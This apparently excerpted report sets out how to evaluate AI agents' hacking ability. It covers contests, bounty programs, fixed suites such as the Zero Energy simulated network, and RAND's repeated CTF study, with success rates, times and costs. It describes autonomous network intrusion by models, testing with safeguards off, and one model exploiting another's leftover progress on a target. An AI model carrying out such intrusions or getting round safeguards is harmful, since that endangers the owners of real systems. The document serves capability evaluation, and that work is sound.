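One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Three successes in three attempts raise that lower limit to 37%, and 12 in 12 raise it to 78%. A contest with 50 problems gives a better estimate of the agent's average success rate, but includes only one attempt at each problem.

Developers also choose which results to publish. If an agent is equally likely to finish anywhere in the field, and its developer announces only the best of five contest results, that result will on average be in the top 17% (1 ÷ 6). Developers can be just as selective about fixed tests, but outsiders can rerun a public suite and check.

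Other missing information is harder to recover because teams seldom publish what they spent or how often a person stepped in. Opponents' own use of agents has also changed what a rank means, as at BSidesSF. By the time the next model arrives, the contest is over and its solutions are public. An evaluator can reuse the problems, but they are then a fixed suite like Cybench.

Live tests have advantages that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Outside teams may get better performance from a model than its evaluators did, which Palisade meant its contests to test. The owners of real systems can also confirm whether a reported flaw deserves action, as they did for XBOW.

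### What controlled tests now show

The strongest recent evidence from a controlled test concerns Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger defences than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who gives these results:

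| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. If GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network only once, in a contest, the fastest run might have been the only public evidence. With 12 successes, the institute could also show that the result was reliable, at least on this network.

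The test was nearly saturated on its first use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the next two models never failed a completed run, so the success rate can no longer separate the strongest models. Time and cost still can, as they do for the two Astra models.

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a refusal could not be mistaken for a lack of ability. On the university network, Claude Code and another agent refused the task and found nothing, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal. Testing without safeguards gives a better estimate of what an attacker could do after getting round them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it does not show what an ordinary customer could do, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

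This kind of evidence directly affects how a developer classifies a model. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. A leaderboard rank could not determine the rating, because most contest problems are not hardened targets.

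Some controlled tests are not close to saturation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels do not reliably match how difficult the challenges are for agents.

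#### RAND's repeated test

Fixed problems also let researchers measure change over time. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused CTF problems from an earlier study at RAND, a research organisation. Participants in the RAND study had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and participants almost never solved the harder problems. In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same problems to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

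Between the studies, the models improved and an agent that runs its own commands replaced a chatbot, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed. A person also occasionally had to deal with a stalled process. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress another model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs are probably too low. Resetting every machine between runs would avoid this.

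#### The absent defenders

Neither RAND's problems nor Zero Energy had defenders who could respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours. In a real company, someone might notice during that time and cut off the attacker's access, as Anthropic said it did in the Cathedral case. The attacker would then have to find another way in or work more quietly, which usually means more slowly.

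Defenders don't always make a company harder to attack, because real staff make mistakes and can be deceived. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include active defenders, but acknowledge that these tests cost more to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. It would then be hard to compare two agents that faced different defenders. The college defence contests had a similar problem, because teams faced different attackers.

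### Which test answers which question

The entries below describe how each kind of test normally works, but evaluators can improve on some of them, for example by requiring logs in a contest.

| Question | Open contest | Bounty program | Fixed suite or simulated network | Live network with hired testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent solve problems whose answers it has not seen? | Yes | Yes | Only while the problems stay private | Yes |
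| How often does it succeed? | No, usually one run | No, failed attempts stay hidden | Yes, with repeated runs | No, usually one run |
| Is the new model better than the last one? | Only if both enter the same contest with the same harness | No | Yes, until both clear the test | Only before the owner fixes the flaws |
| Does the model or the harness make the difference? | No | No | Yes, by changing one at a time | Partly, with several agents |
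| How does it compare with people? | Only if organisers know who used AI | Roughly, because people choose different targets | Only if people attempt the same tasks | Yes, for a small group |
| Do a system's owners accept its findings? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What can it do with safeguards off? | Only if the developer enters that version | Only if the developer uses that version | Yes, with the developer's cooperation | Only with the developer's cooperation |
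| Can it get past active defenders? | Only in formats with live opponents | Seldom, because owners rarely report their response | Only if the test includes them | Only if staff respond as they would to a real attack |
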